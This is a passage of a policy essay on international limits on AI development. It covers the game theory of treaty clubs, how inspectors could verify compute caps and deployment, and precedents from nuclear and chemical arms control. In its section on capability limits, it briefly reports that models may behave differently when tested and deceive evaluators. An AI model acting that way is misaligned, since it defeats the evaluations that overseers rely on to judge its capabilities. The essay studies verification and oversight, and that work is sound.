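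For example, suppose there are ten identical states. Whenever one restrains its AI developers, each of the ten gains 3 because everyone is a bit safer. The state that restrains its developers also loses 10.

If only one state restrains itself, it gains 3, gives up 10 and ends up 7 worse off. If all ten restrain themselves, each gains 30, gives up 10 and ends up 20 better off. But each would do even better as the one exception, because it would gain 27 from the other nine and give up nothing.

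Some of these states could form a club that does whatever is best for its members jointly. With three members, each would gain 9 and lose 10 by acting, so the club would not act. With four, each gains 12 and comes out 2 ahead. If one of the four left, the other three would stop acting and the leaver would get nothing, so it stays. A fifth state would net 5 by joining (it gains 15 and loses 10) but gets 12 by staying out, so it stays out, as do the rest. The stable club therefore has four members, who net 2 each, while the six free riders get 12 each.

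Keohane's point about repeated dealings suggests a solution in which all ten states restrain themselves and threaten to stop for good if any of them cheats. A cheat would gain an extra 7 once but lose 20 in every later round. However, the other nine would get nothing if they carried out the threat, and 17 each if they continued without the cheat. They would be strongly tempted to forgive, and a government that foresees this has little reason to fear the threat. In Barrett's repeated model, a threat counts only if the other states would not rather forgive.

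### Nordhaus's climate club

Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, proposes a penalty that members would be happy to impose. Each member would commit to a minimum price on carbon emissions and charge the same small tariff on all imports from non-members. He avoids tariffs based on the carbon in each product because they would affect only traded goods. American coal-fired power stations emit a great deal, but the country exports less than 1% of the electricity it generates. Tariffs on AI services would have a similar problem, because a state that builds frontier models for its own army and companies would hardly notice them.

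Nordhaus tested the idea in a model that divides the world into 15 regions, each of which joins only if membership benefits it. He tried four carbon prices, with tariffs from 0 to 10%. With no tariff, no region joined at any price. At $12.50 or $25 per ton of carbon dioxide, a tariff of about 2% or more brought in every region. At $50, a 5% tariff secured more than 90% of the possible gains, though two regions stayed out even at 6%. At $100, even a 10% tariff did not bring in every region. He also ran the model without penalties, starting with a coalition of the countries that had binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. The coalition broke up in every run.

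The results at $100 are a warning to advocates of a strict AI limit. As the carbon price rises, membership becomes more expensive, but the tariff on outsiders stays the same. Some countries then choose to leave and pay the tariff, and each departure leaves fewer members to impose it. At mid-range tariffs, the club with the $100 target achieved a lower average carbon price than the club with the $50 target. By analogy, penalties that would make states accept testing before release might be far too weak to make them accept a low compute cap.

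In Nordhaus's example, with a $25 carbon price and no tariff, the United States does better outside the climate club by $8.2 billion a year. If the other rich countries have joined and the tariff is 4%, it does better inside by $44.1 billion. Of this change, $15.6 billion comes from the tariffs it would face as an outsider, and $36.7 billion from the tariffs it would impose on the remaining outsiders as a member. Nordhaus relies heavily on the fact that importers with market power can gain from a small tariff, because foreign sellers lower their prices.

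### Critical mass

Penalties can also change the outcome of the ten-state example, but only if enough states impose them. Suppose each member of the club imposes a penalty of 1 on every outsider, and neither gains nor loses by doing so. An outsider then loses 4 if the club has four members and 9 if it has nine. The table shows the position of a state deciding whether to join.

| Members already in the club | Result if it joins | Result if it stays out, no penalty | Result if it stays out, penalty of 1 per member |
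|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 12 | 8 |
| 6 | 11 | 18 | 12 |
| 7 | 14 | 21 | 14 |
| 8 | 17 | 24 | 16 |
| 9 | 20 | 27 | 18 |

Without penalties, a state always does better by staying out. With them, the two choices are equal at seven members and joining is better from eight, which makes eight the critical mass. A club that reaches eight will grow to ten and stay there, because a state that left the full club would fall from 20 to 18. A club of five, six or seven will lose members until it is back to four. Clubs of four and ten are therefore both stable, even though the rules and the states are identical.

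So a small club's failure to attract members doesn't show that a large one would fail, and a club can impose penalties faithfully for years without growing. One remedy is an entry trigger, a clause under which the treaty takes effect only after a set number of states have ratified it. With a trigger of eight, a state could ratify early and have no obligations until the club was big enough to keep its members.

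Nordhaus largely avoids this problem because tariffs in his model benefit the countries that impose them. He estimates that the United States would gain $23 billion a year from a club in which it was the only member, so a founder would not need to wait for others to join. AI clubs may well lack a penalty that benefits the states imposing it.

States differ in how much they would give up by limiting AI, and the states that matter most for AI would give up the most. Suppose nine ordinary states have formed a club, and the tenth is a frontier state that would lose 25 through restraint. If it joins, it gains 30 and loses 25, for a net gain of 5. If it stays out, it gains 27 from the others and loses 9 to penalties, for a net gain of 18, so it stays out. To make joining equally attractive, the nine would have to increase their combined penalty by 13, to about 2.5 per member. If only five states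 imposed penalties, each would need to impose about 4.4. A club of middle powers therefore needs either many members or a few that can impose heavy penalties.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

*Retaliation.* The example assumes that outsiders accept the penalties, and Nordhaus assumes much the same. He wants countries to amend trade law to permit the tariffs and forbid retaliation, and warns that adopting his scheme carelessly could endanger the trading system. Suppose each outsider retaliates with a penalty of 1 on each member. With six outsiders retaliating, each of the four founders goes from 2 ahead to 4 behind, and they would do better to drop their own penalties. The critical mass rises to nine. Retaliation thus does the most damage to a club that is just starting, and a frontier state could probably retaliate more forcefully than an ordinary one.

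*The cost of punishing.* Nordhaus points out that many sanctions hurt those who impose them, as when Europe raises its own energy prices by sanctioning Russian energy companies. Refusing to sell chips, or the machines that make them, is similar because the seller loses a customer, perhaps its biggest. If a penalty hurts the member that imposes it as much as it hurts the outsider, the nine in the example would each lose about 2.5 a round to obtain restraint worth 3 a round to them. That is worthwhile if the frontier state gives in quickly, because the losses then stop, but not if it holds out for years. Each member would also prefer the others to do the punishing, so the club has a free-rider problem of its own.

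*Disagreement about the risk.* The 3 in the example represents a belief about how much safer restraint makes everybody. If all ten states thought it was worth only 1, even a club of ten would just break even, and nobody would have a reason to found one. Doubt matters much less once a club exists, because an outsider gets most of the benefit of other states' restraint whether or not it joins. It mainly compares the cost of joining with the penalty for staying out. A frontier state that saw no danger in AI would join the other nine at a penalty of about 2.8 per member, hardly more than a state that believed in the danger would need. Founders therefore have to be convinced of the risk, but a holdout like Trump's America could in principle remain unconvinced and still find membership worthwhile. In practice, a government that thinks the danger is imaginary would probably see the penalty as an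 attack and retaliate.

A country that refuses to limit AI might hope to gain such an economic or military advantage that nobody could punish it afterwards, whereas one that stays out of a climate club will still need to trade in ten years' time. If the frontier state thinks it has an even chance of escaping the penalties this way, they deter it half as much, and the nine must double them to about 4.9 each. The prize for winning also gives it more to lose by holding back. Penalties on AI would therefore have to hurt early, before the advantage appeared. Chinese models have trailed American ones by only months, which gives some reason to doubt that any country could escape for long. But governments act on what they expect, and Trump talks as if the prize would last.

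### What if one defector is enough?

In the arithmetic so far, each state's restraint adds to the total benefit. Climate change mostly works this way, because a ton of carbon dioxide does the same harm whoever emits it. If nine of ten equal emitters cut their emissions, the world gets about nine-tenths of the benefit. Disease eradication works differently, because a virus still circulating in one country can spread to all the others again, so nearly complete success may not last.

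If restraint on AI resembles eradication, the incentives change. Suppose each of the ten identical states gains 30 if all of them restrain themselves and nothing if even one doesn't. A state that left a full club would save 10 and lose 30, so no state wants to free-ride, and the club needs no penalties. But a state that expects another to defect has no reason to give up 10 for nothing. Cooperation therefore depends on whether the states trust one another, and good verification could help more than any tariff. A single government that doubts the danger, or finds restraint too burdensome, could also deprive every state of the gain, so it could demand a great deal for its cooperation.

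Nordhaus briefly discusses an intermediate case, in which disaster follows if total emissions pass a threshold. Several combinations of countries could then keep emissions below it. He suggests that such an arrangement might withstand one country's temptation to leave, but not several countries entering and leaving together.

The danger determines which of these cases AI resembles. Misuse of openly released models is close to the single-defector case, because once one developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, and other developers' caution does little to help. Withholding a model that only its owner can run is more like cutting emissions, because each additional provider gives criminals another chance to get access.

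How much a partial agreement reduces the risk of losing control of AI depends on how dangerous each project is. If ten unrestrained frontier projects each have an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. If nine stop, it falls to 5%, so stopping most projects removes most of the risk. But if each project has a 90% chance of causing a catastrophe, a catastrophe is practically certain with ten projects and still 90% likely with one. An agreement with holdouts is therefore much more worthwhile to people who think the risk is moderate, while people who think frontier AI is extremely dangerous have more reason to insist that everybody join.

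Partial restraint may also slow progress. If all American developers stopped at some level of capability and Chinese developers continued, the present Chinese lag suggests that progress beyond that level would be delayed by some months. The delay might be longer if the Chinese companies had been learning from American models. A delay of a few months would be useful to governments mainly if they used it to prepare defences.

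If one defector is enough to defeat the limits, a club of middle powers that restrained only its own developers would achieve nothing while the United States and China stayed out. The club might at least keep developers from moving to its members' territory if each state's restraint helps even when others don't join.

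## What could inspectors check about AI training and deployment?

A club can punish a state for breaking a compute cap only if it detects the violation. Its inspectors would need to count the AI chips, locate the data centres that hold them, check what the declared chips are doing, and search for undeclared chips. A lower cap is harder to verify because a state needs fewer chips to break it.

### How many chips does a violation take?

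Each chip in the hypothetical cluster described earlier performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what a developer might get from an H100, the Nvidia chip that researchers often use as a unit of computing power. A thousand such chips would take 29 days to perform 10²⁴ operations. A hundred thousand would take about 145 days to perform 5 × 10²⁶, Epoch AI's speculative figure for training Grok 4.

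| Size of training run (operations) | 100 chips | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 2.9 days | 7 hours | 42 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 10²⁴ | 289 days | 29 days | 2.9 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ | 7.9 years | 289 days | 29 days | 2.9 days |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 396 years | 40 years | 4 years | 145 days |
| 10²⁷ | 792 years | 79 years | 7.9 years | 289 days |

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. By the draft's estimates, the cap would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴). The draft comes from the Machine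 Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers want to stop anyone building AI far smarter than humans until it is safe. They set the cap low because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and they think setting it too high would be a much worse mistake than setting it too low.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and ways of verifying them. Four set a cap, ranging from MIRI's 10²⁴ operations to 10²⁷. To exceed the cap within a year, a violator would need 80 chips at the lowest limit and about 80,000 at the highest.

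For this reason, MIRI's draft would also ban post-training above 10²³ operations and require monitoring of any cluster of more than 16 H100s. Sixteen of these chips would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so in theory these limits close most of the gap. But 16 H100s fit in two ordinary AI servers, and inspectors would have to find every larger installation.

### Counting chips and placing them on a map

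New chips would be relatively easy to track because so few companies can make them. TSMC fabricates the chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make that memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that the most advanced factories need. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that an agreement could follow each new chip from fabrication through packaging to a registered data centre. If the tracking failed, governments could halt production, since so few factories are involved. Tracking would reveal how many chips each company buys, which companies would rather keep private, but it would reveal nothing about their models.

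But developers have already bought millions of chips that nobody tracked in this way. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and the rest to smaller firms and unknown owners. It also matched chips to particular buildings, but it looked only at large facilities, which held 15% of the total.

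Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the 4.5 million chips, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. Most of these probably belong to companies with nothing to hide. A government can also demand sales records that a research group cannot. Still, a million chips would be enough for a thousand clusters, each able to exceed MIRI's cap in a month.

Once a chip is on the register, inspectors can check where it is without visiting it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a method in which a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes five milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres from the server. An owner can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem further away, but cannot make the signal travel faster. Inspectors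 must also be sure that the reply came from the right chip, so each chip must hold a secret key that nobody can extract.

This reveals little about the owner's business, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* rates it as not invasive, but it shows nothing about what the chip is doing. To check use, the paper suggests comparing an owner's declared use with its line of business, which export-control officials already do to some extent, and auditing how much computing power cloud companies supply to each customer. Such audits are more intrusive, and nobody yet uses them for export controls.

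### What are the declared chips doing?

In the process Baker and colleagues describe in their July 2025 report, a developer first declares what it ran on its chips, ideally through technology that keeps the details confidential. Inspectors then have to establish that the declared work happened as described, had the required properties, and accounts for everything the chips did. The UN Scientific Advisory Board observes that rules in the EU, the United States and China rely on developers' own reports, which don't remove the need for outside verification.

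Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification, three using equipment and three relying on people. A full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself, so if states built all six, anyone cheating would have to get past every one.

| Layer | What it could establish | What it might expose | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Which code, model and data the chip ran, from records it keeps | Models, data and code, unless the analysis is confidential | Some versions are already common, but nobody has made them secure enough to use against a determined state |
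| Taps on the network between chips | Whether the traffic fits the declared work | The same, because the traffic carries parts of the model and data | Owners could add some versions to existing chips; the strongest need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors outside the chip, such as power meters | Whether the declared work is reproducible and adds up to what the chips could have done | Little from the sensors, but a rerun needs the code and data | Technical problems unsolved; needs separate trusted computers |
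| Whistleblower programmes | Anything an employee knows, including hidden sites | Whatever the employee discloses | Could start soon; effectiveness unclear |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between accounts | Whatever staff let slip | Could start soon; effectiveness unclear |
| National intelligence | Potentially any violation | Whatever spies can obtain, with no agreed limit | In use already, but other states cannot easily check the findings |

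These layers are meant for activities that use thousands of chips for several months. A run of 10²⁴ operations on 1,000 chips for 29 days is smaller than that, so the report's fairly hopeful conclusions apply better to a high cap than to MIRI's.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026) sorts the options into three complementary approaches. Roughly, oversight-based verification relies on people, proof-based verification on calculations, and infrastructure-based verification on equipment. The approaches don't quite match the six layers, since a rerun is a calculation that depends on equipment for its evidence.

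An inspector with good access can establish almost anything about a declared project. Some governments already have such access at home. Technology analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* that Chinese regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms behind a public AI service. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has proposed going further by having an independent evaluator work inside the laboratory with continuing access to training.

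Oversight is the most mature approach, but it also exposes the most information. An evaluator with an employee's access could learn how to build the model as well as how large it is. It is hard to imagine OpenAI giving that access to a Chinese official, or DeepSeek giving it to an American one. Each government could inspect its own developers instead, but the other would then have to trust its inspectors. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

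Cryptographers have developed ways to prove that a computation was done correctly without revealing the data that went into it. As Lawfare explains, one party runs agreed code on its private data, and the other sees only the result but can be certain that it came from the right code and data. A developer could in principle prove that a training run stayed below 10²⁴ operations without revealing anything else.

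Recomputation is a similar but cheaper method. During training, the developer saves copies of the weights at regular intervals and gives inspectors a digital fingerprint of each copy, a short string of characters that would change if anyone altered the file. Later, the inspectors rerun the training for randomly chosen intervals on a computer they trust and check whether they get the same weights. If the developer faked 5% of the intervals and the inspectors rerun 50, the chance that they find at least one fake is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

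The inspectors' computer has to hold the developer's code, data and weights while it does this, so both sides need to trust that nothing leaves it. AI chips don't always produce exactly the same numbers when they repeat a calculation, so inspectors must tolerate small differences, and a cheat may be able to hide something within them. A developer could also pass every test honestly and still carry out a second, forbidden run that it never declared.

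*Infrastructure.* Equipment in the data centre could catch that second run. Harack and colleagues outline one such scheme. Each data centre would contain special-purpose verification hardware, and a separate data centre, which both sides have checked, would analyse the records without revealing them. Inspectors would compare the work the developer declared with the total its chips could have done.

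The comparison has to be very precise to enforce a cap as low as MIRI's. A data centre with 10,000 of the chips assumed above performs about 10²⁵ operations in 29 days. If inspectors can account for only 90% of those operations, the missing 10% is 10²⁴, enough to reach the cap. With 100,000 chips, an error of 1% over the same period is enough. If the cap were 10²⁷, a 10% error in the larger data centre would take about eight years to add up to a violation. Precision is difficult because real chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and the amount varies from job to job. Baker and colleagues list estimating how much computation a given job should have used as an open research problem.

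A simpler rule might be enough for inspectors, such as allowing a data centre to run existing models but not to train new ones. Chip monitoring under MIRI's draft begins with this distinction. The distinction is not always clear, because in much post-training the model generates many answers, which looks like ordinary use, and the developer then adjusts the weights to favour the good ones.

Both sides also have to trust the equipment. If the verification features are inside an American-designed chip, China has to believe that the chip isn't also sending data to American intelligence. Devices outside the chip are easier for both sides to examine. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) proposes a way to record everything that enters and leaves a cluster even when the parties have no processor that they both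 trust. Someone would still have to work out whether the records were consistent with the rules.

### What did engineers build in 2026?

Several groups went from proposing verification equipment to building it this year. The hardware firm Amodo is building a pilot recomputation system with network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The startup Lucid Computing is fitting monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers inside a research cluster, where a government-funded team tries to defeat it. That team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures. This makes Lucid's trial more informative than Amodo's, since verification equipment is only useful if it withstands attempts to defeat it.

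Anthropic released FlashProve on 2 November. The software produces a cryptographic proof that a particular model generated a particular reply, without revealing the model's weights. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports a test on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens (the word fragments that models process) takes up about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in 17 seconds.

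Producing the proof takes about 72 times the GPU time of running the model normally, and 94 times at the heaviest load tested, so a provider could hardly prove every reply. But if it proved one reply in a thousand, chosen by the checker, it would need only about 7% more computing power.

FlashProve also works on a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, whereas providers normally use floating-point arithmetic. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies generated in the normal way matched the whole-number model's preferred token at every position. Providers would have to change how they run their models or accept a looser check. Anthropic describes the code as an unmaintained research artifact and has announced no plans to use it in its commercial services.

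None of these trials covered a frontier training run, let alone one owned by a government determined to cheat. FlashProve verifies replies, not training, and the hardware trials involve racks rather than data centres with 100,000 chips. The trials also did not show that American and Chinese officials would both trust the same device. Shih and colleagues say more research and testing will be needed to find arrangements acceptable to both countries.

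Governments could still verify a complete halt. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a post by a blogger who says he is no expert, argues that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres run again. Koopmanschap and Barten likewise treat cutting the power as the reliable last resort. The unfinished technology therefore mainly affects how much useful computing states must give up for verification. Few will agree to limits if switching a chip off is the only way to be sure it isn't training a forbidden model.

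The equipment itself may be cheap. Rodriguez and Cox, describing a proposal called Plan A, say the hardware would initially cost a few billion dollars and add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. These estimates come from the plan's supporters, and nobody has yet deployed the equipment at scale.

### Searching for undeclared chips

Even a perfect system for monitoring declared chips would not detect an undeclared data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* does not address this problem. Koopmanschap and Barten think verification will fail here first as violations come to require less computing.

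Large sites are hard to hide. A facility with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs a cooling plant that looks out of place on a building of its size. In one study, an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below. At a site with 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Electricity records also become less useful as sites shrink, since millions of ordinary commercial customers each use about as much power as a site that small.

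The 10,000-chip figure is based on a single study of public images, and intelligence agencies may do much better. But the figure also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the facility. Koopmanschap and Barten say that if sites were deliberately concealed, inspectors could not rule out ones with between 10,000 and 100,000 chips.

Ten thousand hidden chips would take about eight years to exceed a cap of 10²⁷ operations but only three days to exceed MIRI's cap. States could therefore police the higher cap reasonably well with satellites, but it would allow a training run twice the size of Grok 4's. If the cap were low enough to stop today's frontier developers, a cheat could break it with a cluster too small for satellites to find.

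Supporters of Plan A argue that verification is feasible because about 99% of AI computing power is in large data centres that states could declare, as Rodriguez and Cox report. If so, the other 1% of 20.2 million chips is about 200,000 chips, enough for 200 clusters of 1,000. The supporters add that a covert project on smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open ones. This is a good reply if the open projects keep advancing, but it doesn't help much under a freeze, when a covert project can catch up.

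Insiders may reveal sites that satellites miss, since people have to buy the chips, install them and run the training, and any of them might talk. But a smaller site employs fewer people who could reveal it. A challenge inspection, in which one party demands access to a suspected site at short notice, is useful only once something has aroused suspicion, and finding nothing at one site doesn't rule out a violation at another. Harack and colleagues count it among the main challenges of AI verification that one discovery proves a violation but no single search can prove that there isn't one.

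A club without the United States and China would know far less about the developers it worries about most than about its own members. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) distinguishes methods that need little or no access to the suspected country, methods that need its approval, and methods that depend on rules about hardware. The club could watch an outside country with satellites and spies, but interviews, network taps and power meters inside that country's data centres generally require its consent.

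### Why a fixed cap weakens

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. If training efficiency tripled every year, a given result would take a twenty-seventh of the computation after three years, and a cap of 10²⁴ operations would permit a model as capable as one that takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations to train now. That is more than six times Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2 Thinking, the Chinese model that outscored the much larger Grok 3.

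To keep capabilities where they are, the parties would have to lower the cap to about 3.7 × 10²² by then. A cheat could reach that in 29 days with 37 chips. Even the 16 chips that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored could reach it in 67 days, if the efficiency gains worked on so small a cluster. Better chips would reduce these numbers further. States might therefore agree on a cap that they can verify when they sign it, but lower it each year until they can no longer verify it after a few years.

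The tripling rate is an assumption, and an agreement could slow it. MIRI's draft would restrict research into better algorithms as well as large training runs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers how governments could check such restrictions. Inspectors could monitor chips and interview researchers, since testing ideas requires computing power and few people can currently advance the frontier. But AI systems may soon do more of the research themselves, and then keeping track of a few hundred experts would no longer be enough. A ban on research is also more intrusive than a ban on large training runs, because inspectors would have to look for ideas, which can be written on a whiteboard.

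The growing supply of chips limits how long a pause on AI development can last. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause agreed between two rival countries, either of which might advance in secret. As computing power grows, a secret project reaches the frozen frontier sooner, and the other country has less time to respond. In this model, the countries can sustain cooperation as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs neither of them more than it gains from cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to nearly 32 months. That figure depends too heavily on Gan's assumptions to plan around, but it suggests that cheaper monitoring would prolong an agreement without making it permanent.

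### Checking a limit on deployment

Inspectors checking a condition on deployment at a company that serves millions of customers from large data centres need to know whether the model it is running is the one that passed the tests. FlashProve and TRACE both address this problem. TRACE, a standard described in Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence*, uses hardware security features to produce a tamper-resistant record of the software an AI agent ran and the policies that applied to it. TRACE takes less computation than a cryptographic proof, but anyone relying on it has to trust the chipmaker.

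Copies of a trained model are much harder to control than its training. Training takes months on thousands of chips, but anyone who obtains the weights can run the model on far fewer. In the FlashProve tests, eight H100s were enough to run the 400-billion-parameter Llama model, and MIRI's draft begins monitoring only at 16. Inspectors who struggle to find a cluster of 1,000 chips have no realistic chance of finding every set of eight. If a developer or a thief publishes the weights, withdrawing approval will not retrieve them.

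Inspectors can sometimes establish whether two AI models share an origin. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) describes a tool that does this by comparing the models' structure and looking for patterns in their weights that tend to survive further training. It might show that a company had released a modified version of a banned model under another name. But the tool needs both sets of weights, so it can't examine a model whose owner keeps its weights private.

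A deployment limit is therefore easiest to verify for mass-market services and hardest for secret users, including the military. Armies are unlikely to let a rival's inspectors examine the software in their drones, and Harack and colleagues expect severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile AI devices such as weapons.

### Checking a limit on capabilities

Several governments already have experience measuring what a model can do. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to InfoCom's *Η αμερικανική κυβέρνηση θα αξιολογεί νέα μοντέλα AI πριν από τη διάθεσή* (2026). Developers often give CAISI versions with some safeguards reduced or removed. This helps evaluators because a model that refuses to discuss pathogens may still be able to give detailed information about them,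 and a thief could remove the refusals. But CAISI works with developers who have agreed to take part, and it doesn't present the tests as compulsory for the whole market.

Success on a test, such as designing a working cyberattack, is good evidence that a model has a capability. Failure is weaker evidence that it lacks one, because the evaluators may have prompted the model badly or given it too little time or too few tools. Another developer might also improve the model later with extra training. A rule that a model must score below some level therefore relies on weaker evidence, because it treats failure on a test as proof of compliance.

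Models may also hinder inspection by behaving differently when tested, according to the expert review chaired by Bengio. The Indian Express reports that China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 now lists models that deceive evaluators as a risk and asks developers to validate safety during training. The framework is guidance and gives outside evaluators no legal right to continuing access.

More access would help. Evaluators who could examine a model throughout training might notice a sudden drop in its scores, or find that a little extra training restores an ability it had seemed to lack. But they would also see more of the developer's secrets. Evaluators, in turn, want to keep their test questions secret, because a developer who knows them can train the model to get them wrong. The mutually checked data centre that Harack and colleagues propose could hold the model and the questions and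 release only the score. It could show that a particular model got that score on that test, but not that the test had revealed everything the model could do.

Some advocates of limits prefer compute caps for this reason, despite the caps' faults. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that an ideal agreement might allow a dangerous project only after an international body had approved a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe. The paper uses training-compute thresholds as a stand-in because researchers don't yet understand AI safety well enough to say what a convincing safety case would contain.

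## How have rival states verified arms agreements?

No government has yet used the new AI verification equipment on a rival that might cheat. Weapons inspectors have dealt with such governments for decades, under agreements on nuclear material, chemical weapons, biological weapons and nuclear tests. They have checked states' declarations well but have been much worse at finding what states hide. The big discoveries have usually started with a defector, an exile group or a spy.

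### Nuclear material

The IAEA checks that countries without nuclear weapons are not diverting uranium or plutonium from power stations and laboratories to make bombs. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 obliges those countries to accept IAEA inspections, known as safeguards. A country declares its nuclear material, and inspectors measure samples, install seals and cameras, and compare what they find with the country's accounts. If something is wrong, the IAEA's 35-member board can report the country to the UN Security Council. The IAEA cannot impose sanctions itself, as Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) explain in *Governing dual-use technologies*, a set of case studies on lessons for AI.

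At first, inspectors concentrated on the sites that countries declared. They visited Iraq's declared facilities throughout the 1980s and reported nothing amiss, while Iraq exploited this focus by working on enriching uranium elsewhere. By the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had come very close to acquiring a nuclear weapon, according to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019). Inspectors learned how large the nuclear programme was only after Iraq lost the war and the Security Council gave them access to almost any site. Even then, Iraq concealed parts of that programme and most of its biological weapons programme until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family dispute.

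The IAEA's board responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol. A country that accepts it must also declare its uranium mines, its factories that make equipment such as centrifuges, and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places, usually at 24 hours' notice, and swab walls and machines for the hard-to-remove particles that enrichment leaves. The protocol is voluntary, and although more than 140 countries have brought it into force, Iran applied it only from 2003 to 2006 and from 2016 to 2021.

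An exile group exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002, and IAEA inspectors then confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations. In a 2015 deal with six powers, Iran accepted limits and extensive inspections in return for sanctions relief. The IAEA verified that Iran complied, even for a while after the United States left the deal.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board again found Iran in breach, for failing since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities at several sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, the United States joined on 22 June, and the IAEA decided at the end of the month to withdraw its inspectors. This account comes from an IAEA report of November 2026, which the Iranian news site Tabnak published in Persian.

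The IAEA (2025) told its board that by November 2025 inspectors had returned to many of Iran's undamaged facilities, but not to the bombed ones. Another war began in February 2026. That November, Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reported only one instance of access, a September visit to the Bushehr power station. The IAEA said it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared nuclear material in peaceful use, and the board had already referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years.

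The IAEA estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%. If all of it was at 60%, it contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, and the IAEA counts 25 kg as roughly enough for one bomb. Nobody outside Iran can now confirm where this material is. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) points out that this is a failure of verification, not evidence that Iran diverted the material. Because inspectors had been there, other governments still know fairly precisely how much is unaccounted for.

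### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans a whole class of weapons for all 193 members, including the United States, Russia and China. Its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), supervises the destruction of stockpiles and visits civilian chemical plants. By July 2023 it had verified the destruction of all the stockpiles that members had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes, most of it Russian and American.

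Members do not always declare everything. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes, but its forces continued to use chemical weapons. OPCW investigators gathered enough evidence for the members to suspend some of Syria's rights in April 2021. Wasil and colleagues report that Russia used its veto to protect Syria in the Security Council, so the strongest penalties were unavailable. (The government responsible fell in December 2024, and its successor let inspectors search for what remained.)

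Russia finished destroying its declared stock of chemical weapons in 2017. Six months later, someone poisoned a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury with Novichok, a nerve agent that Russia had never declared. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denies responsibility. An assassin needs only a few grams of nerve agent, and inspectors may have little chance of finding so little, even under a regime that can account for 72,000 tonnes.

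Any member of the convention can demand a challenge inspection to search for hidden weapons. Inspectors can arrive 12 hours after giving notice, and the accused country has no right to refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority (31 votes). However, the accused country can keep inspectors out of the site for up to 108 hours after they enter the country. It can also cover sensitive equipment or limit inspectors to a random selection of rooms.

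No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever demanded a challenge inspection. An accuser may have to reveal its intelligence, and it will look foolish if inspectors find nothing. The accused might also retaliate by demanding to see one of the accuser's secret sites. American law allows the president to refuse a challenge inspection on national-security grounds, although the convention does not. The right to demand an inspection could still deter cheats, since they cannot be sure that no state will use it, but nobody has a good way to measure this. The right has not settled every accusation. Wasil and colleagues report that when the United States accused Russia of using chemical weapons in Ukraine, the OPCW called the evidence "insufficiently substantiated" and did not open an official inspection.

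### Biological weapons

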